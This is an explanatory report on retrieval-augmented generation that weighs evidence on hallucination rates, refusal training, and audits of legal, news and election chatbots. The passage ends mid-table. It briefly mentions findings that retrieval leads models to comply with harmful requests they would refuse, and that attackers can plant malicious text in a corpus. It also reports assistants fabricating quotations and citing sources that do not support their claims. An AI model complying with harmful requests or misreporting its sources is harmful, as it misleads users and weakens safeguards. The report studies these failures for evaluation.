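# Does retrieval augmentation reduce hallucination, and what does it do to a model's safety alignment?

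## What retrieval augmentation does, and what hallucination and safety alignment mean

Retrieval augmentation, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives a large language model documents relevant to a question before the model answers it. Lewis and colleagues described it in 2020, and it has since become a common way to connect a chatbot to a company's files, a body of case law or the web. Developers credit the added text with making answers more reliable. Since 2025, several research groups have found that it also leads models to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

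Few people expected the second finding. The conventional view, as *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) describes it, is that a system answering from trusted documents should be safer than the bare model, and that the main danger is an attacker planting malicious text in the collection. Whether either claim about RAG holds depends on what changes when an operator switches retrieval on and what people mean by "hallucination" and "safety".

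### The pipeline

The main parts of a RAG system are a retriever, which searches a collection of documents (the corpus), and a language model, which writes the answer. Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the corpus into short passages, or chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with a 400-token overlap between neighbouring chunks. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) cut English Wikipedia into about 20.5 million passages of at least 1,000 characters each.

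The retriever scores each passage for relevance to the query. Some retrievers match words, and the standard method for this is BM25. It scores a passage higher when it contains the query's words, gives rare words more weight than common ones, limits the credit for repetition, and adjusts for the passage's length. Dense retrievers compare meanings instead. An embedding model converts the query and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The retriever then picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's.

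OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" and three candidate sentences. One dates the first lunar landing to July 1969, another names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon, and the third is about eating a moon cake. A simple measure of shared words ranks the moon cake sentence first, at 40%, and gives the landing sentence 0% because it has "lunar" instead of "moon". Comparing embeddings ranks the landing sentence first, at 65%, followed by the Armstrong sentence at 43% and the moon cake sentence at 28%.

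Word matching does better on exact strings. Anthropic's post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (September 2024) gives the example of a user who searches a support database for "Error code TS-999". A dense retriever may return pages about error codes in general, while BM25 finds the page containing that code. Many systems therefore run both and merge the rankings. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), reports that the combination often outperforms either method alone. In Anthropic's tests, a standard set-up left 5.7% of the relevant documents out of its first 20 chunks. One cause is that a chunk can lose its context. For example, a sentence reporting 3% revenue growth is hard to find if the company's name appears three paragraphs earlier. Adding a short explanation to each chunk, searching by both methods and re-scoring the results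 with another model reduced the share missed to 1.9%.

The retriever passes on only the highest-scoring passages, the "top k". An and colleagues used five. OpenAI's service returns up to ten by default. Anthropic tried five, ten and 20 passages and got the best results with 20, though it warned that extra text can distract a model.

The last step joins everything into one input. An and colleagues write it as

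r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

where q is the user's query, D the retrieved documents, i an instruction about how to use them, G the language model and r its response. The sign ⊕ stands for the template that joins the pieces into a single text. Without retrieval the expression is

r = G(i′ ⊕ q)

The prompt without retrieval leaves out the documents and also uses a different instruction. An and colleagues used "You should only use the following documents" (i) with retrieval, and an instruction to use only the model's own knowledge (i′) without it. They kept the wording as similar as they could, but the model with documents still receives a different task, one closer to summarising sources than to answering from memory. If its behaviour changes, either the documents or the instruction could be the cause.

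Without retrieval, the model answers the moon question from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without any document. The date will almost certainly be right for an event this famous, but for an obscure one the model might give a fluent wrong date, and the user would have no source to check it against. With a dense retriever and k set to two, the model receives the landing sentence and the Armstrong sentence and takes the date from the first, which the system can show the user as the source. A retriever that ranked by shared words alone, with k set to one, would supply the moon cake sentence, and the model would have to decline to answer or rely on its parametric knowledge.

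Researchers have also fed retrieved text into a model's internal layers, or used it to adjust the probabilities of the output words. Li and colleagues report that adding the text to the input is still the most common approach because it is simple and works with existing models.

### Two kinds of hallucination

Li and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to research on automatic summarisation, where it meant content unfaithful to the source document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how the meaning widened as models became more capable, until many authors used the term for any fluent statement that is wrong about the world.

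Recent surveys distinguish factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination is a statement that conflicts with real-world facts; *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also includes unverifiable claims. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the text that the model received. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article said that the regulator approved it in 2019. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) extends the category to answers that ignore the supplied text or invent details absent from it, and notes that the problem is worst in settings such as RAG, where documents may conflict with what the model learned in training. Other authors categorize hallucinations slightly differently.

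An answer can be faithful to the retrieved document without being correct, and vice versa. If the corpus contains a misprint dating the first moon landing to July 1968 and the retriever returns it, a model that answers "July 1968" is faithful to the document but wrong. If the retriever returns only the sentence about Armstrong, which gives no date, a model that answers "July 1969" is correct, but the document doesn't support its answer.

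RAG may reduce the number of false statements a model makes, but it also allows a new kind of error, in which the model misreports the documents it retrieved. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether RAG reduces hallucination in the same system, if one counts only false statements and the other counts only statements the documents don't support.

### Trustworthy answers

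Users want more than truth and support from an answer. Li and colleagues name accuracy, consistency, verifiability and traceability as critical in medicine, law and finance. For a single answer, this means that it should be correct, the documents should support it, and a reader should be able to trace each claim to its source. Most people would also want the system to withhold an answer when it lacks the information to give a correct one.

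RAG makes answers easier to trace because the operator has a record of which passages went into the input. Li and colleagues describe an interface that lets users see how an answer draws on the retrieved passages. But a record of the input does not prove that the model relied on those passages. For example, the unsupported "July 1969" could carry a link to the Armstrong sentence, and readers who did not follow the link could mistake it for evidence.

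Whether a system should withhold an answer depends partly on its instructions. A model given only the moon cake sentence and told to use nothing else should reply that the document does not answer the question, even though it could state the date from memory. That would irritate users of a general assistant, but a law firm that wants every statement to rest on its own files might insist on it.

### How models learn to refuse

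Safety alignment is training that makes a model decline harmful requests and avoid harmful or biased content. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes the company's traditional method, refusal training. This method treats each user prompt as either safe, so the model should comply fully, or unsafe, so it should refuse.

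The training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model sample requests paired with the responses it should give. To make these samples for its reasoning models o1 and o3, OpenAI gave a model each request with the relevant safety policy and recorded its reasoning and answer. A judge model, which labels answers, then filtered out the unsafe ones. The final training examples omit the policy text from the request, so the new model must learn to apply the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded when it refuses or complies correctly.

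A model trained in this way can be sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical information. It refused the one that sounded malicious and fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe-completion" training, which bases the reward on the content of the output. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A severely unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still score well. In a controlled comparison, the new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on openly malicious ones about the same.

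Most public work on refusals uses short requests with no documents attached. An and colleagues point out that developers design safety fine-tuning mainly for use without retrieval, whereas a RAG model must synthesise information from documents. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety*, tested how far safety training on short requests carries over to long inputs. They fine-tuned two open models on ordinary long-document data mixed with either HH-RLHF or BeaverTails, two widely used public collections of safety examples. Safety on long inputs improved only a little. They also built a dataset of long inputs with safe responses, which helped more than a version with the same questions and responses but without the long context. A separate benchmark, also called *LongSafety* (2025), found that models gave safe answers less often with long inputs than with short ones, and that safety reminders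 in the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it.

This evidence applies only partly to RAG. Huang and colleagues' training examples average 40,900 tokens, whereas five Wikipedia passages of the minimum length An and colleagues used total just over 1,000. The results are a reason to doubt that refusals learned on short requests will carry over to every other kind of input, but they do not show that a few paragraphs are enough to weaken those refusals. Commercial developers' private training data may also contain more documents than the public collections do.

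Retrieval also makes refusals harder to interpret. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model's unwillingness to fulfil a harmful request from its inability to find the answer in the documents. A model told to answer only from articles on arboretums may decline a harmful request just because the articles do not help. They argue that this should not count as true safety. The same model may comply if it has a more useful document.

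### Fixed pipelines and search agents

In the fixed pipeline described so far, the system retrieves once, using the user's query, and then the model answers. If that search returns poor material, the model cannot search again. Some systems repeat the search by a simple rule, such as each time the model has produced a set number of tokens.

In a search agent, the model decides when to search, what to search for, how to judge the results and when to stop, according to *SoK*, a review of such systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026). At each step the model chooses whether to retrieve, reason, use another tool or finish, and the outcome goes into a working memory that lasts for the whole task. The final answer is y = G(M), where M is everything in that memory. M depends on the model's earlier choices, whereas in the fixed pipeline the retriever selects D before the model does anything.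 If an agent asked about the moon found only the Armstrong sentence, it could search again for the date of Armstrong's flight.

Commercial products now mix the two designs. In OpenAI's *File search*, the model decides whether to call the search tool. According to OpenAI, the tool then automatically rewrites the query, splits a complex question into several searches, searches by both keyword and meaning, and re-ranks the results.

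The difference between a fixed pipeline and an agent affects how far experimental results generalise. An and colleagues tested a fixed pipeline, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the retriever and gave the documents directly to the model, so that a bad search could not be mistaken for good behaviour. An agent can refuse a harmful request before the first search, between searches or after reading the results. It may also answer from memory without searching, in which case a test labelled "with retrieval" measures a model that has read no documents.

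## The case that retrieval reduces invented facts without retraining

A language model stores what it learns in training across billions of numerical weights. No single weight holds the name of Peru's president, so a developer can't simply overwrite the name when the president changes. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that this makes updates expensive and the origin of an answer hard to trace. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025) describes the knowledge in a model's weights as "static, unverifiable, and expensive to refresh".

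Because a corpus is ordinary text, an operator can correct an entry, check its date, delete it, or show it to the user as the source of an answer. Updating the index costs far less than retraining a large model. Supporters of RAG also expect fewer invented facts, because a model with the relevant passage in its input can copy or paraphrase it instead of guessing. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), RAG is now the default for businesses that want a model to answer questions about their own documents.

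### Swapping the index

The original RAG experiments included a direct test of whether new documents change a model's answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a dense retriever with BART-large, a language model with 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Their corpus was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Unlike most RAG systems today, theirs needed special training: they trained the language model together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions. The system estimated the probability of an answer as

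p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y the answer, and the sum runs over the highest-scoring passages z. The first factor is the retriever's estimate of how relevant a passage is, and the second is the language model's probability of giving that answer after reading it. An answer therefore scores well when relevant passages make it likely. In this version, called RAG-Sequence, a single passage informs the whole answer. Another version, RAG-Token, can draw on a different passage for each token.

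To test updating, Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and compared it with their 2018 index. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates and asked the system who held each position, switching the index but not the model's weights. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. Accuracy was much lower when the index and the year did not match. The system named 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index.

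This is strong evidence that the answers followed the documents. But the test of updating was about as easy as one could design, since each question used the same template and asked for one well-documented fact. The system still got about three in ten answers wrong with the right index.

Lewis and colleagues also found that retrieval could make up for a smaller model. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, RAG scored 44.5%, while T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model answering from memory, scored 34.5%. In another test, RAG and plain BART each wrote quiz clues for given answers. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues and judged RAG's more factual in 42.7% of them and BART's in 7.1%. For most of the remaining pairs, they rated both clues good or both poor, or did not reach a majority. These ratings compare the two systems but don't measure how often either stated something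 false.

### Fewer false statements in conversation

A year later, Shuster, Poff and colleagues at Facebook measured that in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021). They used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of written conversations between two people, one of whom could consult Wikipedia. The models had to write that person's next reply. For the human evaluation, they chose conversations on topics that did not appear in the training data.

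The annotators, researchers from the same lab, rated 100 model responses. They saw the conversation, the human's actual reply, the text the human had relied on, and the retrieved document that shared the most words with the model's reply. They marked a reply as a hallucination if any of it was factually incorrect or mixed up different ideas. This mostly measures factuality, as defined earlier, rather than faithfulness to the retrieved text.

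BART without retrieval hallucinated in 68.2% of its replies. With five retrieved documents, the rate fell to between 7.9% and 21.0%, depending on how the system combined them. In one conversation, plain BART wrote that the footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it correctly described him as French and born in 1977.

The share of replies containing some correct knowledge rose from 34.1% to at least 81.4%, so fewer factual claims do not explain the drop in errors. Replies became somewhat less engaging in most versions, which Shuster and colleagues attribute to some models sticking too closely to the retrieved text.

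Retrieving more documents sometimes increased hallucination. The version with the lowest hallucination rate hallucinated in 7.9% of replies with five documents but 19.8% with 25. RAG-Token's rate also rose, from 17.0% to 21.5%, even as its automatic scores for word overlap with the human replies improved. A developer who checked only those scores would have missed the extra errors.

The corpus can also go out of date. One retrieval-based reply called Henry the current manager of the football club Monaco. He held that job when the Wikipedia copy was made but had since left. Someone must keep the corpus current, although that is much easier than training a new model.

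The sample was small, the raters worked alongside the researchers, and BART without retrieval was so unreliable that there was a lot of room for improvement. These limits can't fully explain such a large drop, but we can't infer much from its size about how retrieval affects a model that already makes few errors.

### Retrieval against further training

The main alternative to retrieval is to train new facts into the model, most simply by continuing pretraining on the raw text of the new documents. Another alternative is to edit individual facts in the weights, as *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) describes.

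In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft compared this with RAG. They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from the articles, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept 910. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more than 10,000 questions about events of 2024, each designed to require several facts. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on questions paired with their answers. Both tests gave four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

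| Study and model | No documents | With retrieval | Trained on raw text | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | not tested |
| Ovadia and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | not tested |
| Ovadia and colleagues, Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
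| Yang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 23 to 43 percentage points. Training on the raw text helped much less, and it made Llama 2 worse than guessing in the 2023 test. Ovadia and colleagues got better results by adding ten paraphrases of each passage to the training data, which raised Mistral's accuracy to 58.8%. They suggest that a model must see a new fact in many forms to learn it. Their test favoured retrieval, though, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a particular passage in the corpus, and the retriever only had to find that passage.

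Training on questions and answers beat retrieval in all three of Yang and colleagues' comparisons. However, one model generated the training questions and another generated the test questions, both from the same event descriptions, so the fine-tuned models had probably been trained on many of the tested facts. They had also been trained to choose among four options, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning can mix learning facts with learning a task's format. A developer using this method would also have to write new questions and retrain the model whenever the facts changed.

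With enough synthetic training text based on a set of documents, a model can answer questions about them as accurately as one that is given the documents. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, a 2025 Meta paper, Lin, Berges and colleagues had a model devise ways to study each document, such as paraphrasing it, quizzing itself or linking it to other facts, and then use them to write training text. After training on about four billion words of this text, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 66.3% of a set of obscure Wikipedia questions. The same base model scored 65.9% when given the relevant documents, and 7.4% without the documents or the extra training. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar tie on a reading-comprehension test, where a model trained on 120 million tokens of synthetic text scored 91.27% without the passages and the original model scored 91.38% with them.

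Those results show that models can learn new facts reliably, but the training takes a lot of generated text and works less well on some questions. On questions about companies' financial disclosures, Lin and colleagues' trained model scored 26.8%, while the base model scored 44.4% when given the documents. They attribute the gap to questions that require reasoning as well as recall. When they expanded the training material to four and then 16 times as many Wikipedia documents, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They could recover it by changing the training settings and mixing in more general text, but covering all of Wikipedia took a trillion generated tokens.

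Many of these comparisons use Wikipedia, which models have usually been trained on. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tried to avoid this problem by using five datasets that include fictional patient records, company earnings reports and technical support notes. Qwen3-8B averaged 24.9 points without documents and 73.6 with the correct document in its input. Full fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers about the document averaged 59.8, and LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, averaged 64.5. Methods that store the document as a compressed form of the model's internal state came closer to the full text, at 70.6 and 73.4.

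Tests that supply the correct document overstate how well retrieval works, since a real retriever sometimes misses it. Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore also tested the models with whatever the retriever found. Ordinary RAG's performance held steady or improved as the number of retrieved documents rose to ten. But when each technical support note had its own LoRA, accuracy fell from 57.4% with one document to 23.5% with the weights for three merged. Full fine-tuning also damaged some of the model's other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

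RAG can supply new facts without retraining, but it does not teach a model how to use them. A model may overlook the right passage or rely on an irrelevant one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RAFT, a training method for this problem. Each training example contains a question, a document with the answer and several distractors, and the model learns to quote the useful document in its written reasoning before it answers. *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (2025) likewise argues that further training can improve a model's use of specialist knowledge.

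Developers don't need to repeat this sort of training each time a fact changes, as they would if they trained the model on the facts themselves. It also differs from fine-tuning a model on the corpus and then adding retrieval. In Ovadia and colleagues' test of recent events, that combination did worse than adding retrieval to the original model. Mistral scored 81.0% with the combination and 87.5% with retrieval alone.

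### Current models with search on and off

Most of these experiments used small models. In 2025, OpenAI published error rates for GPT-5, a larger commercial system, with web browsing enabled and disabled. Each rate is the share of false claims in the model's long answers to test questions. For gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, browsing reduced the rate from 1.1% to 0.7% on LongFact-Concepts, from 1.4% to 0.8% on LongFact-Objects, and from 3.7% to 1.0% on FActScore.

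The relative reductions range from about a third to almost three-quarters, but the absolute reductions are small because the model made few errors without browsing. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and GPT-5 may have answered some questions without searching, as any search agent can. Newer models may gain more or less from search.

The gains may be greater for details that are hard to remember exactly, such as academic references. The researcher Asai reports in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access. That is about half GPT-4o's rate, but still far too high for a literature review.

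Models that can browse still make many errors on everyday questions. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For o3, an earlier reasoning model, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. Both models could browse, so much of the difference must come from something else, such as how each model uses what it finds.

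A model may also make fewer errors because it declines to answer more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and 24% correctly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 26% wrongly, but it also answered slightly fewer correctly (22%) and declined to answer the other 52%. Comparisons of a model with and without search should therefore report correct answers as well as errors. OpenAI's browsing charts for LongFact and FActScore do not report both.

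The prompt can also affect the comparison. *HiFi-RAG* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 on events after its training data ended, scoring answers by their word overlap with a reference. The score was 0.202 for the bare question, 0.277 with a better prompt and 0.292 with search, so about five-sixths of the improvement came from the prompt. Word overlap partly rewards a matching style and doesn't count false statements, so this is weak evidence about hallucination. But it shows that a developer could easily credit retrieval with an improvement that came from rewriting the prompt.

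### A trial with law students

Benchmarks test the model without the checking that most professionals would do. A 2023-era model such as GPT-4 can invent court cases, and lawyers who rely on it may repeat them. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026; working paper 2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested whether newer tools reduce this problem, in what they describe as the first randomised controlled trial of the two technologies involved.

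Upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses RAG, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. The sample was 127 students, according to Empirical Economics of AI's *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*, a dataset listing still under review. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The reasoning model deepened the students' analysis, while Vincent AI did not introduce more hallucinations.

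This is good evidence that a RAG tool can make people faster without making their work less reliable. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, one of the researchers argues that the right comparison is between lawyers with AI and similar lawyers without it. But the trial does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because Vincent AI and o1-preview are different products. A proper test would give students the same model with its legal database switched on or off. The students could also catch a tool's mistakes before submitting their work, so the result does not conflict with audits that find errors in the raw output of commercial legal tools.

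### From clean documents to safe answers

The evidence for reliability supports the conventional view that RAG with trusted documents is safer than the model alone. If a system's answers follow its documents, and the documents contain nothing harmful, its answers should be harmless too. On this view, a hospital could make an assistant safer by connecting it to a carefully reviewed set of clinical guidelines.

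In 2020, Lewis and colleagues said that grounding RAG in Wikipedia made its output more factual and easier to control, though they warned that no source is likely to be entirely accurate or free of bias. They thought that people could misuse RAG to produce abuse, spam or misleading content, as with the earlier language model GPT-2, but "arguably to a lesser extent".

The index-swapping experiment supports the first premise, at least for simple factual questions. It provides no evidence about whether a model will still refuse a harmful request that comes with documents attached.

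A model given clean documents can still use what it already knows. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. They saw how this could happen when the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. The retrieved passages mattered most as it began each novel's title, and after the first token it no longer seemed to depend on a particular passage. BART without retrieval could complete the titles from their opening words. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the documents helped draw out knowledge already stored in the model.

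## The case that retrieval changes the errors rather than removing them

RAG can lower a system's error rate but make the remaining errors harder to catch, because they often come with links to real documents. A lawyer can spot an invented case by searching for its name. If the case is real but the court decided the opposite of what the answer says, she has to read the opinion to find out. Most of the evidence for this sceptical view comes from audits of commercial products.

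### Legal research tools

By early 2024, the two companies that dominate American legal research were selling RAG chatbots. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, it put the same questions to GPT-4 without any documents.

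They registered their 202 questions before the test so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a place or date, such as whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

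The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support its claim. They marked refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lacked citations for their key claims. A grader who had not seen the original marks re-graded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

This test of support is stricter than a test of faithfulness, because an answer that accurately reports a retrieved case still fails if the case comes from the wrong jurisdiction or a later court has overruled it.

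| Tool | Accurate, with support | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three, which is consistent with retrieval helping. But Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, had a lower rate largely because it often failed to give complete answers. It produced almost as many hallucinations as accurate answers. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool may have scored worst of the three partly because its answers were the longest, and longer answers have more chances to include an error.

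LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test and said it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations were hallucination-free. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes or regulations. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate.

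One of their examples shows that a false answer can come with a working link. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it named a real case that a different judge had decided. The retriever probably chose the case because its text uses the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

The 17% to 33% range is not an estimate of how often lawyers get bad answers, because Magesh and colleagues made the questions difficult to test whether RAG had solved the problem as the vendors claimed. They also ran the test in spring 2024, and the underlying models have improved a lot since.

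### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger audit with the BBC the following year, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking the assistant in each prompt to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising.

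The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. These figures cover more than hallucination, since an answer could fail on sourcing just because it gave no sources.

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the sourcing figure would be about 18% and the overall figure about 34%. Gemini often credited a broadcaster by name but linked to a different site or gave no link. The EBU and BBC suggest that the request to use a particular broadcaster may have caused this. If so, ordinary users would see it less often.

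Despite this gap in sourcing, all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. Perplexity's citations were much better than Gemini's, but its answers were about as likely to be wrong.

The assistants also misquoted people. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave three quotations. It had apparently invented two and reworded the third. It cited BBC articles for all three.

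Some errors may have come from the model's memory instead of the retrieved documents. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer that named him as the current pope. Gemini cited nothing, so it may not have searched.

The journalists doing the grading had some reason to be strict, because they were judging how rival products used their own employers' work, and the EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. But anyone can check the misquotations and outdated facts against the originals, and other researchers have found similar results. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a replication by a Polish readership research organisation.

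The products were also improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and some of the products and models had changed, so the comparison can't show whether better retrieval was responsible.

### Audits of newer chatbots

In October 2026, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven chatbots and AI search products on real voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error and 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG ran part of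 the test through a developer interface. IFPG said its own comparison with the web version had produced similar results.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, reported a much higher figure for the same elections, finding at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models. But Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that the news agency AFP, which reported the result, didn't say how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers. Without those details, we can't tell how much of the eightfold gap comes from the questions, the products or the grading. IFPG's figure is more useful because its report at least separates clear errors from misleading claims and outdated advice.

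The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-known misinformation, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But the same chatbot could answer correctly one day and wrongly the next, and sound equally confident both times.

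One of Gemini's errors shows how a model can go wrong with fresh information. On 4 August, Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals, so the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. Gemini could hardly have learned such recent figures in training, so it had probably retrieved good data and then combined it badly.

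### Checking citations one statement at a time

*SourceCheckup*, an automated method from *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), tests whether the links in a medical answer can be trusted, which an overall error rate doesn't measure. It splits the answer into separate statements, downloads the cited pages, and checks whether at least one of them supports each statement.

GPT-4 with web search did not invent any web addresses, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that none of the cited pages supported. This measure is demanding because a single unsupported statement fails the whole answer. If each statement had a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only 54% of 12-statement answers would be fully supported.

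The problem also affects deep-research products, whose search agents read many pages and write a long report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two tests of them. In DRBench, which contains 100 PhD-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 50 citations would contain 11 unsupported citations if OpenAI Deep Research wrote it and three if Claude did. In DRACO, which uses 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

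We can't compare the two sets of figures directly, because DRACO grades reports against detailed scoring guides and DRBench measures the share of citations that are accurate. Both tests use hard research tasks, so neither gives the error rate for a typical web search.

Deep-research systems also add new steps where errors can enter. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, one agent plans the work, several others write short research notes, and a writer produces the report. If a note misreports a page, the writer can copy the error into the report, and checking the report against the notes would not catch it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that such systems should link each important claim to specific evidence and make it easy to check, rather than only list everything the agent did.

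### Where the remaining errors come from

The errors in these audits fall into four groups, depending on where the process failed.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example from law | Example from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | The retriever supplies text about another subject, place or time | Lexis+ AI explained the "moral wrong doctrine" from a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way, citing a BBC article from 2006 |
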